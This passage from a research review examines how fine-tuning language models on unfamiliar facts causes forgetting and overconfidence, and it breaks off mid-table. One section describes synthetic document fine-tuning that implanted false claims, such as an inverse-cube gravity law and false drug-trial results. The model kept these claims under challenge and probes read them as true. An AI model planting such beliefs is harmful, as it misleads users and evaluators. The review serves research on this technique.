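The equation predicts 44.2% accuracy if all the examples are known and 36.4% if half are unknown, a drop of 7.8 points. The measured accuracy for the half-unknown set was 38.8% at convergence. For an entirely unknown set, the equation predicts 28.6%, and the measured accuracy was 25.8%. The equation is right about the direction and rough size of the effect, but its predictions can be off by two or three points.

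It also helps explain why early stopping works. If the model has fitted only a tenth of the unknown facts in the set where half the examples are unknown, those fitted facts make up 5% of all examples and lower the prediction by just 0.4 points.

The model fits unknown facts late in training, so a regression alone can't separate their effect from the effect of long training. When the unknown facts were filtered out of the data, long training did little damage, which is stronger evidence that the facts themselves cause the harm.

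The harm also spread to other kinds of question, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make a model worse at naming founders it used to know. Gekhman and colleagues tested the models on seven relations that were absent from the training data, including who founded an organisation and who wrote a book. The coefficients were smaller, at +3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unknown ones, with an intercept of 36.2. The equation fitted these results more closely, with an R² of 0.95. Replacing half of the known facts with unknown ones, again assuming the model fitted every training example, would lower accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 7.8 for the relations used in training.

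### Training on one category at a time

The researchers then trained models on facts from a single SliCK category, keeping the number of examples the same. They also trained one on the natural mixture in EntityQuestions. Each cell shows accuracy at early stopping, then at convergence.

| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions | WeaklyKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
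| HighlyKnown | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% | 9.0% → 8.5% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% | 12.1% → 12.9% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% | 8.6% → 17.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% | 6.5% → 12.2% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% | 67.6% → 61.7% | 14.1% → 14.8% |

After training to convergence on unknown facts alone, the model answered 55.8% of HighlyKnown questions correctly, down from 95.6% at early stopping. That is about 980 more wrong answers to questions that the original model had answered reliably. The small gains on WeaklyKnown questions offset little of this loss.

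Training on the natural mixture lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown questions by only 2.5 points, even though more than a third of its facts were unknown. The much larger drop from training on unknown facts alone is therefore a poor guide to what happens when the training set also contains many known ones.

Training on MaybeKnown facts gave almost 10 points higher accuracy on MaybeKnown questions than training on HighlyKnown facts, and accuracy on HighlyKnown questions did not meaningfully drop. The original model answered MaybeKnown questions correctly under some prompts but not others, so training on similar facts probably taught it to recall the answers more reliably. HighlyKnown examples help less with this because the model already gets them right every time.

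Training on MaybeKnown facts can still do harm. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained two other models on such facts alone, by training a small set of added parameters. They then sorted the facts into categories again. In Qwen2-7B, 21% of the HighlyKnown facts had dropped to a lower category, and for 9% the model no longer gave any correct greedy answers. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 14% and 1%. Some of these drops were due to chance, because the categories depend on randomly chosen prompts, but Li and colleagues attribute much of the change to the training.

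### Early stopping and filtering as remedies

Early stopping takes little extra work because it requires only a set of development questions. But a general assistant learns many tasks at once, and the best point to stop may differ between them. The development questions must also test the knowledge the developer wants to preserve, or a drop in accuracy could go unnoticed.

Filtering out unknown facts allows longer training but requires identifying them first. SliCK needed more than 15 million answers to sort the whole dataset, and it works only where a program can grade the answers. Even so, Gekhman and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 adopted the principle by trying to keep their fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pre-training.

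Filtering also discards examples that could teach a model to abstain. The researchers instead kept the unknown questions in the half-unknown set and replaced their answers with "I don't know". At early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 abstentions. With the original answers, it got 43 right and 57 wrong. The new labels therefore led to about 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones per 100 questions.

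Training the relabelled model to convergence made it answer slightly fewer questions but did not reduce its accuracy on those it answered. This suggests that the harm comes from learning to state the unknown facts, not merely from seeing questions about them.

All these results come from one model giving short factual answers. The training data contained no other tasks, such as summarising or programming, and adding them might change how quickly a model forgets.

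### When one kind of fact is entirely new

The damage depends on how unknown facts are distributed across the training data, as well as on their overall share. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found severe damage when every training example of one kind was new, even though the rest of the data was familiar.

They invented 3,000 people and gave each a birth year, death year, field of study and university. They taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 2,000 of these people by continuing its pre-training on short biographies. Half of those people supplied known facts for fine-tuning, and the other half supplied test questions. The remaining 1,000 supplied unknown facts. Unlike Gekhman and colleagues, they could control exactly what the model had seen.

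They trained the baseline model for three epochs on known facts of all four kinds. In each variant, they replaced all the facts of one kind with facts about the unknown people and left the other three kinds unchanged. They also tested the models on real questions from EntityQuestions, and the baseline answered 19.9% of them correctly.

| Kind of fact replaced | Accuracy on that kind, baseline | Accuracy on that kind, after replacement | Accuracy on real questions, after replacement |
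|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Field of study | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy on the replaced kind fell by at least half in every case. Accuracy on the other three kinds fell by at most about three points, probably because the training data still included known examples of them.

Dang and colleagues then varied how many facts of one kind were unknown to the model. When they kept the known facts of that kind, accuracy fell slowly at first, then sharply as unknown facts became the majority. When they deleted the known facts, accuracy fell steeply even if only a few unknown ones remained. For instance, if they replaced 5% of the birth years with unknown facts and deleted the other 95%, unknown facts would make up less than 2% of the whole training set but all of its examples about birth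 years.

This is good evidence that a few known examples of each kind of question protect a model. It is weaker evidence that a handful of unknown facts does so much damage, because deleting the known examples also removes training on answering that kind of question correctly, which may account for some of the loss.

The pattern also appeared with real facts. Dang and colleagues used four EntityQuestions relations, such as capitals and occupations, and replaced all the examples of one relation with unknown facts. Accuracy on that relation fell by an average of 37% relative to the baseline, compared with 3% on the other three.

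Larger models also lost accuracy in the experiment with invented people. After one epoch, accuracy on the replaced kind fell by 81% in Qwen3-8B and 74% in Qwen2.5-32B, again in relative terms. The small model lost 52% after one epoch, about as much as after three.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that unknown facts are nearly harmless at early stopping. At that point, PaLM 2-S answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly, even when all its training facts were unknown. But Qwen2.5-1.5B had learned more of its unknown facts, correctly answering about half of its unknown training questions after three epochs, whereas PaLM 2-S had fitted only a few at early stopping. The number of epochs may matter less than how many unknown facts the model has fitted. The invented biographies may also have been easier to forget than facts learned in pre-training.

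Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy when the new facts appeared inside reasoning problems. In one task, the model had to recall the year a person died and add ten. Training on this task with people unknown to the model reduced its accuracy on the same task from 68% to 9% for people whose death years it had learned. Most other reasoning tasks were barely affected. Across the 12 reasoning tasks that Dang and colleagues tried, the harm spread more to simple factual questions than to other kinds of reasoning.

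### Instruction data and scientific models

Most fine-tuning examples contain more than one fact. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, worked with detailed, human-written answers to ordinary questions. They used token probabilities to find the quarter of claims the original model was most uncertain about, then had another model rewrite the answers without those claims.

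After three epochs of training on the full set of original answers, 50% of the claims Llama 3.1 8B made in biographies were true. Removing the uncertain claims from the training data raised this to 71%. The same change raised Qwen2.5-14B from 50% to 54%. Wu and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar claims can reduce truthfulness even in short training runs.

The study is more direct evidence for Schulman's original conjecture about guessing than for factual forgetting. It doesn't establish that the models forgot facts, because the biographies mixed facts the models had known with facts they never knew, and the rewritten examples could have taught the models to make fewer risky claims. Llama's answers did become less informative, which fits the second explanation.

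Scientific models offer a less controlled test. Developers fine-tune them on research papers, which contain many specialised facts. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to write a paragraph on each of 2,500 concepts from five broad fields and then cite relevant publications. Seven of the models were scientific versions of others in the test. The researchers' benchmark, SciFactCheck, measures how many of the claims are supported by a survey paper on the concept and how many of the citations exist. It also records token probabilities. The arrows run from the general model to its scientific version.

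| Scientific model | Supported-claims score | Citation score | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7B | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0.06 → 0.01 | 0.85 → 0.80 |
| SciTulu 70B | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.30 → 0.18 | 0.81 → 0.84 |
| OpenScholar 8B | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.40 → 0.33 | 0.70 → 0.69 |
| SciLitLLM 7B | 0.65 → 0.60 | 0.25 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.84 |
| SciLitLLM 14B | 0.67 → 0.60 | 0.32 → 0.28 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
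| S1-Base 8B | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.91 → 0.87 |
| S1-Base 32B | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.86 → 0.90 |

Citations got worse in all seven pairs. Support for the claims fell clearly in the SciLitLLM and S1-Base models but hardly changed in SciTulu. OpenScholar scored slightly lower on support but slightly higher on another measure, which checked claims against web pages.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues report that the scientific models as a group had lower token probabilities but used more assertive language. The individual pairs were less consistent, with token probabilities falling in all four smaller models and rising in all three larger ones. The wording changed very little, from a median of 4.84 to 4.87 on a six-point scale of certainty.

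The supported-claims score is also a weak measure of truth. It agreed with human judgements on 61% of claims, hardly more than expected by chance given how often each verdict occurred. The citation check was more reliable, matching manual checks 90% of the time.

The study also didn't establish which facts each model knew before fine-tuning, and the developers used different data and training methods. The decline could have come from new facts, errors in the training data, or a change in writing style. The results are a good reason not to assume that scientific fine-tuning makes a model more factual, but they can't show how much old knowledge the new facts displaced.

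## Does fine-tuning on new facts also make a model more confident?

A model can become overconfident because its accuracy falls, even if its confidence stays the same. Suppose a model's confidence in its answers averages 80% and it gets 80% of them right. If fine-tuning cuts its accuracy to 60% and leaves its confidence unchanged, it becomes overconfident by 20 points. The accuracy losses that Gekhman and colleagues found therefore don't show whether confidence rose, which researchers have to measure separately.

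### Confident errors before any fine-tuning

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025) found that confident errors about unfamiliar people appear during the first stage of training. They trained a very small model, with 44 million parameters, on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They then tested it on these people and on 16,000 others it had never seen.

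For an unseen person, the best a model can do is give each possible answer its overall frequency. If 100 universities are equally common, each should get 1%. The usual score is the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so lower is better. Here it would be 4.6. A model that instead puts 60% on one university picked at random, and divides the rest evenly, has an average loss of about 5.5. A loss above the best achievable level therefore reveals overconfidence. (The figures in this example are invented.)

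The model first learned the overall frequencies, then learned nothing more for a while. When it began to learn facts about individuals, its loss on unseen people soon rose above the best achievable level because it had started to give confident wrong answers about them. It was still less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data, so it could partly distinguish the two groups.

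Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data, called replay, didn't prevent the initial drop, but the model lost less performance in the end.

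Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in the original training caused no such collapse, and accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. This is good evidence that the new facts caused the forgetting, but not that they raised the model's confidence. The model was already overconfident about unseen people before fine-tuning, and the experiments measured performance on the original and newly added people, not confidence about people who remained unseen.

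### More overconfidence from known facts

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that fine-tuning a model on data it already knew caused more overconfidence than fine-tuning it on unknown data. They used the SliCK approach to sort multiple-choice science questions from the OpenBookQA dataset by whether Llama 3 8B already knew the answers. They then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known, and measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen answer.

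Calibration error was lowest after training on unknown questions alone, and it grew as the share of known questions increased. Replacing just a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones increased the error. The same pattern appeared on two other sets of questions outside the training data, and in three other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

When Llama 3 8B was trained on known questions, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. Training raises the probability of the correct answer even when that answer is already the most likely one. Raising the probability from 70% to 99% doesn't change the answer, but it makes the model more confident, and the higher confidence carries over to questions it gets wrong. On unknown questions, the model had to change its answers to fit the training data, so accuracy and confidence rose together.

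After training on known questions, the model's average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers. At step 600, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.85 after training on unknown questions.

Removing known questions from ordinary training data did not reliably improve calibration. Deleting a quarter of them improved it on one dataset but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues instead kept the known questions and penalised high confidence on them, which cut the average calibration error of Llama 3 8B by 57% compared with standard fine-tuning. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because a penalty on confidence can reduce overconfidence whatever its cause.

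The multiple-choice format is another possible explanation. If a model never picks the right option, it must assign a higher probability to a wrong one, and training on that question lowers that probability. This could make the model less confident in general, and such training differs from teaching an obscure fact about which the model had no firm answer. However, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on medical questions they had converted to an open-ended format, so the multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation.

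### Why the two results are compatible

Zucchet and colleagues measured confidence about people who weren't in the model's training data, while Wang and colleagues measured average calibration on ordinary test questions, many of which the model could answer. A model could become better calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident about the questions it can't answer.

The training also differed. Zucchet and colleagues trained a tiny model from scratch for 16,000 steps, only on biographies. Wang and colleagues started from finished chat models, which already had broad knowledge, and tracked them over hundreds of steps.

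The two kinds of overconfidence may have a common cause, since both appeared as the model mastered its training examples. A model has mostly mastered known facts before fine-tuning begins, so its confidence can quickly exceed its accuracy. With unknown facts, this might happen later, once the model has memorised them. Gekhman and colleagues' fine-tuned model memorised its unknown facts only after many passes through the data, so a short training run could end before this overconfidence appears. Neither study tested this explanation.

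### Calibration after other kinds of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can harm calibration even when its purpose isn't to teach facts. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than their pre-trained versions, whether or not the questions used a chat format. If a model becomes more overconfident after fine-tuning on new facts, it is therefore hard to tell whether the new facts are the cause without a comparison model that had the same training on known facts.

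The effect also depends on how researchers measure confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers 216 combinations of six models, three tasks (translation, reading comprehension and maths) and twelve confidence scores. Some scores use token probabilities, and others use the agreement between repeated answers. The study tests how well each score ranks answers by quality, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration. After fine-tuning, the ranking was worse in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant).

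Token probabilities tended to rise as training went on, whether or not the answers improved, although the ranking didn't change in a consistent direction. For Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension, confidence rose while quality fell for 51% of the test answers, and the opposite happened for 12%. But a score based on agreement between answers tended towards underconfidence, so the same fine-tuned model can look overconfident on one measure and underconfident on another. The study doesn't separate new facts from known ones.

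In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B new facts by fine-tuning it on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then tested it on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, and asked it to state its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on chemistry questions and on instructions in Galician, a language rare in training data. They also tried their own method, FINCH, which takes smaller training steps when the model's predictions are far from the training answers.

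This table shows changes from the original model. The Brier score runs from 0 to 100, and a rise means stated confidence matched outcomes less well.

| Fine-tuning data | Method | Change in TruthfulQA accuracy | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | Ordinary | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| Invented authors | FINCH | −2.6 | +9.1 |
| Chemistry | Ordinary | −5.9 | +1.4 |
| Chemistry | FINCH | +0.2 | +2.6 |
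| Galician | Ordinary | −7.8 | +6.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the invented authors raised the Brier score by 14.7 points, far more than fine-tuning on the other two datasets did. But the Brier score also rises when a model makes more mistakes at the same confidence. Suppose the model had stated 95% confidence for every answer, before and after fine-tuning. A right answer would add 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total and a wrong one 0.95² = 0.9025, so each answer that changed from right to wrong would add 0.90. A 13.9-point fall in accuracy would then raise the Brier score by 12.5 points with no change in confidence.

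The FINCH result is more informative. By the same calculation, a 2.6-point fall in accuracy would raise the Brier score by only about 2.3 points, but the score rose by 9.1, so much of the rise probably came from changes in the stated confidence. The Brier score can't show whether the model became surer of its wrong answers or less sure of its right ones. Prashant and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model on authors it already knew, so the narrow subject or the format of the training data could have caused the damage, rather than the new facts.

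### How firmly a model holds a taught fact

Fine-tuning can make a model state a new claim confidently and defend it, even if the claim is false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B one false claim at a time. For each claim, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. This method is called synthetic document fine-tuning.

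The researchers defined "belief" by three measurable criteria: whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements. For example, to test whether the model used the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

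The model applied most of the false claims in tasks like these. Its agreement with them fell only slightly when the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. It also kept most of them after a debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. When the researchers put a claim in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on it, the model often used it but gave it up when challenged.

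Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. After learning that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used this law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. These probes classified most of the taught claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, built to detect taught falsehoods in Llama 3.1 8B, detected most of them but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended, such as the claim that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. These claims are the most like ordinary new facts, because the model had learned nothing that contradicted them.

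Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a similar result by translating activations in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B into words. They used the frequency of words such as "false" and "wrong" as an internal sign of falsehood. Teaching the model one false claim through fine-tuning made these words rare when it processed that claim, but they remained common for false claims outside its training.

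This training was much heavier than most fine-tuning, where a fact may appear in only one example. The results show how firmly a model can hold a new claim, but it may hold other new facts less firmly.

### New facts in unrelated answers

A newly learned fact can also make a model give wrong answers to other questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on short texts, one at a time. One text ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model used "vermilion" to describe sand, polluted water and human skin.

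Sun and colleagues call this priming. They measured it by dividing the probability of the key word after training by its probability before training, and averaging this ratio over other prompts on the same theme, such as colours. They repeated the experiment with 1,320 texts on PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models.

The best predictor of priming was how surprising the key word was in its text before training. Words with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 caused priming, and more probable words caused very little. The pattern appeared after a model had been trained on the text only three times. Priming was much weaker on other themes, so a text about vermilion had little effect on questions about countries or jobs.

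To test whether surprise causes priming, Sun and colleagues took the 48 texts that caused the most priming and added intermediate descriptions to make the key word less surprising. This reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and PaLM 2 still learned the original text. They also tried discarding the largest 8% of the changes to PaLM 2's parameters, which reduced priming by a median of 96%, again with little effect on learning. They could not explain why priming happens or why discarding the largest changes reduces it.

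Priming is a rise in the probability of one wrong answer, so it doesn't show that the model has become more confident in general. The ratio can also exaggerate the effect. If a word's probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 100, but the model will still rarely use the word. Sun and colleagues did confirm that the model used the key words more often when scores were higher. The model had previously answered many of the affected questions with high certainty, so these were new errors on familiar questions.

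Longer training on synthetic documents can cause a similar problem. Slocum and colleagues taught a model the false claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had performed well in trials. Its approval was in fact controversial, and its maker later withdrew it. When they asked how the US drug regulator evaluates treatments for rare neurological diseases, the model gave Relyvrio as an example and included the false trial results. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data made such mentions less common. Starting each synthetic document with a special marker that the model wasn't trained to produce reduced them further.

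Sutradhar and Roger came closer to testing unfamiliar subjects. They asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real or fictional, then compared the average probability of "real" for the two groups. Some of the fictional things were famous, such as Hogwarts, and others were newly invented, such as the "Ondari River". The gap between the two averages shrank considerably in models fine-tuned on a single false claim, although their scores on general tests hardly changed.

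A smaller gap could mean that a model is more confident that invented things exist, less confident that real things do, or both. The effect may also depend on the claims being false. But the result shows that training on one narrow claim can weaken a model's ability to tell real subjects from invented ones, which it needs to decline questions about things that don't exist.

### Which version of the claim the evidence supports

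The evidence supports a narrow version of the claim that new facts cause confident hallucination. Fine-tuning can make a model confident in the claims it learns, true or false, and can lead it to repeat them where they don't apply. It can also leave a model overconfident about facts it has forgotten, if its accuracy falls further than its confidence.

There is much less support for the broader claim that new facts make a model more confident about everything it doesn't know. Zucchet and colleagues found overconfidence about unseen people before any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues directly compared fine-tuning on known and unknown facts, and found that known facts produced more overconfidence. But neither study measured how fine-tuning on new facts changes confidence on questions the model could never answer, so it could still increase that confidence.

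## Why does learning new facts damage old ones, and can the damage be avoided?

New facts seem to damage old ones mainly when their subjects resemble subjects the model already knows. Kaplan and colleagues concluded this after fine-tuning models on up to a million invented facts, and they found ways to avoid most of the damage in small models. Other experiments suggest that the model still stores many of the lost facts but no longer retrieves them.

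### Three explanations

Kaplan and colleagues compared three possible causes of factual forgetting: habit, lack of room and interference.

Habit is the explanation closest to Schulman's conjecture. A model that learns to guess may do so even when it has stored the fact. If habit is the cause, unknown facts should do about the same damage whatever their subjects look like.

A model also has limited capacity for facts. If it is nearly full, it can store new facts only by displacing old ones. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind.

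Interference would do more selective damage, mainly to facts about subjects similar to the new ones. A model represents similar subjects with similar activations, so a change that makes it answer "Greece" for one place may also change its answers for similar places. New facts about subjects unlike any the model knows should do little harm.

Kaplan and colleagues first reproduced the forgetting in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from EntityQuestions and tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the answer format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell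 to 85–86%, compared with 95–97% after training on known facts alone.

### Invented places and random identifiers

To separate the three causes, Kaplan and colleagues taught the 1.5B model which real countries invented places were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the answer countries and the training settings were the same for both kinds of name. They varied the number of new facts from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them every time.

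With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out facts fell 39 points from its peak, but with random identifiers it fell no more than 4 points at any scale.

They then built two intermediate sets by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations for each kind of name and those for real cities. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

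| New subjects | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Invented names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Invented names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The damage rose with the similarity, as the interference explanation predicts. The answers mattered much less. Kaplan and colleagues also tried invented countries and random codes as answers, and learning a million name-like places caused a loss of 38 to 41 points in every case. Learning a million random identifiers caused a loss of about 4 points.

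Lack of storage space can't explain the difference, because a million facts take up as much space with one kind of name as with the other. They also need little space. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million such facts need at most 8 million bits. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is 3 to 6 billion bits for a model of this size.

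A model with no spare capacity would still have to lose some old knowledge to learn something new, and Marek and colleagues showed that this can happen. They trained models with 6 million parameters mostly on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter before fine-tuning improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. One trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Developers train some small models on even more text per parameter, so limited capacity may add to forgetting in practice.

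The case against habit is weaker. The experiment rules out a habit of guessing that affects all questions equally, but not one that spreads only to similar-looking subjects. Random identifiers look nothing like place names, so the model could learn to guess about identifiers and still answer normally about real cities. Such a habit would also fit the graded results. The experiment also measured only facts the model already knew, so habit could still matter for questions it could never answer.

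Changes in the activations are further evidence for interference. Kaplan and colleagues measured how far the middle-layer activations for held-out places drifted during training, using 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations before and after. Drift reached about 0.05 in the first epoch with either kind of name, as the model learned the format. It then stayed at that level with random identifiers but rose to about 0.11 with name-like places.

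### A model's memory as a sum of products

Kaplan and colleagues explain why similarity matters with a simplified model called an associative memory. Each subject *x* has a key *k*ₓ, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each answer *y* has a direction *u*ᵧ in the model's output. The memory *W* is a table of numbers, and storing a fact adds the product of its answer direction and its key:

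W = Σ (answer direction) × (key)ᵀ

The superscript T turns the key on its side, so that the product is a table with a row for each number in the answer direction and a column for each number in the key. To answer a question about subject *x*, the model multiplies the table by the key and compares the result with each answer direction:

score of answer y for subject x = uᵧ · (W kₓ)

It gives the answer with the highest score. If the answer directions are at right angles, the score for "Italy" is the sum of the overlaps between the subject's key and the keys of all the places stored with the answer "Italy". The overlap of two keys is their dot product, which equals their cosine similarity if both have length 1.

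Fine-tuning adds to the same table. One training step on a new fact with answer *a* changes it by

ΔW = η (uₐ − ū) × (new key)ᵀ

where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and *ū* is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step raises the score of the right answer and lowers the scores of answers the model wrongly favoured. Its effect on an old subject follows by multiplying this change by the old key:

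change in the score of y for the old subject = η × [uᵧ · (uₐ − ū)] × (new key · old key)

The old subject appears only in the last factor, so the disturbance is proportional to the overlap between the two keys. If the keys are at right angles, learning the new fact leaves the old one unchanged.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can lead to forgetting. Suppose the memory holds one fact, that Milan is in Italy. Milan's key is (1, 0), Italy's direction is (1, 0), and Greece's direction is (0, 1), so Milan scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. The model then learns that a new place is in Greece. This step raises Greece's score for that place by 0.7 and lowers Italy's by 0.7.

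| New place | Its key | Overlap with Milan | Its scores after training (Italy, Greece) | Milan's scores after training (Italy, Greece) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergadena | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.10, 0.70 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| Loc_fcfb46ee | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | −0.42, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.20 |

The model learns the new fact in both cases. But learning about Bergadena moves Milan's scores by 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, enough to make the model answer that Milan is in Greece. Learning about the random identifier moves them by only about 0.20, and the answer for Milan stays the same.

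With many new facts, the pushes on an old fact go towards many different countries and partly cancel. What remains behaves like a random walk, so it grows with the square root of the number of facts. Under some simplifying assumptions, Kaplan and colleagues find that the chance of forgetting a fact rises with this ratio:

learning rate × √(number of new facts × mean squared overlap ÷ dimensions of the key) ÷ lead of the right answer

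The "lead" is how far the right answer's score was ahead of its nearest rival's before fine-tuning. Facts the model knew less firmly were damaged more, which fits this account. In the 1.5B model, ordinary fine-tuning cut accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts from about 64% to 43%. The account also explains why the damage levels off. Once the model gives the new answer a probability near 1, *ū* nearly equals *uₐ*, and further training changes little.

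The ratio works less well when the number of facts and their similarity both change. If the measured similarities are the overlaps, the sum of squared overlaps is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, for a million random identifiers, and at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The random identifiers should do more damage, but the drop was about 4 points for them and 10.3 for the places. Part of the 0.45 may come from a component shared by all the model's activations, which would make the effective overlap much smaller. Kaplan and colleagues offer the account only as a guide to which facts do more harm, and it can't yet predict how much harm they do.

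### Weaker attention to the name

Dang and colleagues found a different change inside their models, in the attention given to a person's name just before the model stated a fact about that person. A model's attention layers assign weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. These weights add up to 1, so less attention to the name means more to the rest of the question. In experiments with invented people, attention to the name and accuracy both fell as the share of unknown facts rose. Training on known facts strengthened attention to the name.

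Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, had proved that this kind of change can hide a stored fact. They analysed a one-layer model in which the subject and the question type each add to the scores of possible answers, in proportion to the attention they receive. Suppose a person's name adds 4 points to the right occupation when it gets all the attention, and the question type adds 1 point to a common guess, "actor". The right answer wins if the name gets more than 20% of the attention. For a weakly stored fact that adds only 1 point, the name needs more than 50%. If training cuts attention to names from 60% to 40%, the model loses the weakly stored fact, although nothing has erased it. (These figures are invented.)

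Ghosal and colleagues also proved that training on weakly stored facts pushes attention away from the subject, while training on well-stored ones counteracts this. In their tests on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, training on the better-known half of a dataset gave higher accuracy than training on the lesser-known half, by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, 6 on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions.

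To test whether attention causes the forgetting, Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it was before training. The model forgot much less about the kind of fact that was new, and less on real questions from EntityQuestions. But on those real questions and on the other kinds of invented fact, attention to the name fell further with the penalty than without it. Attention therefore seems to contribute to forgetting, but weaker attention to the name can't fully explain it. The penalty also lowered accuracy by 3.7% when all the training facts were known, because it stopped attention from strengthening.

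A simpler intervention worked better. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and saved a small set of known facts for the end, a method they call KnownPatch. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same data in shuffled order gave lower accuracy. Even a 5% share helped, and attention to the name recovered too. The method also helped with kinds of facts missing from the final set, so it did more than reinforce particular facts. It requires facts the model is known to have learned, but far fewer than filtering a whole dataset would.

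The damage also spread through the wording of questions. Dang and colleagues trained models on reasoning tasks about unknown people, such as determining whether a person's birth year is odd, then tested the models on variants of each task about known people.

| Test questions | Tokens shared with the training task | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
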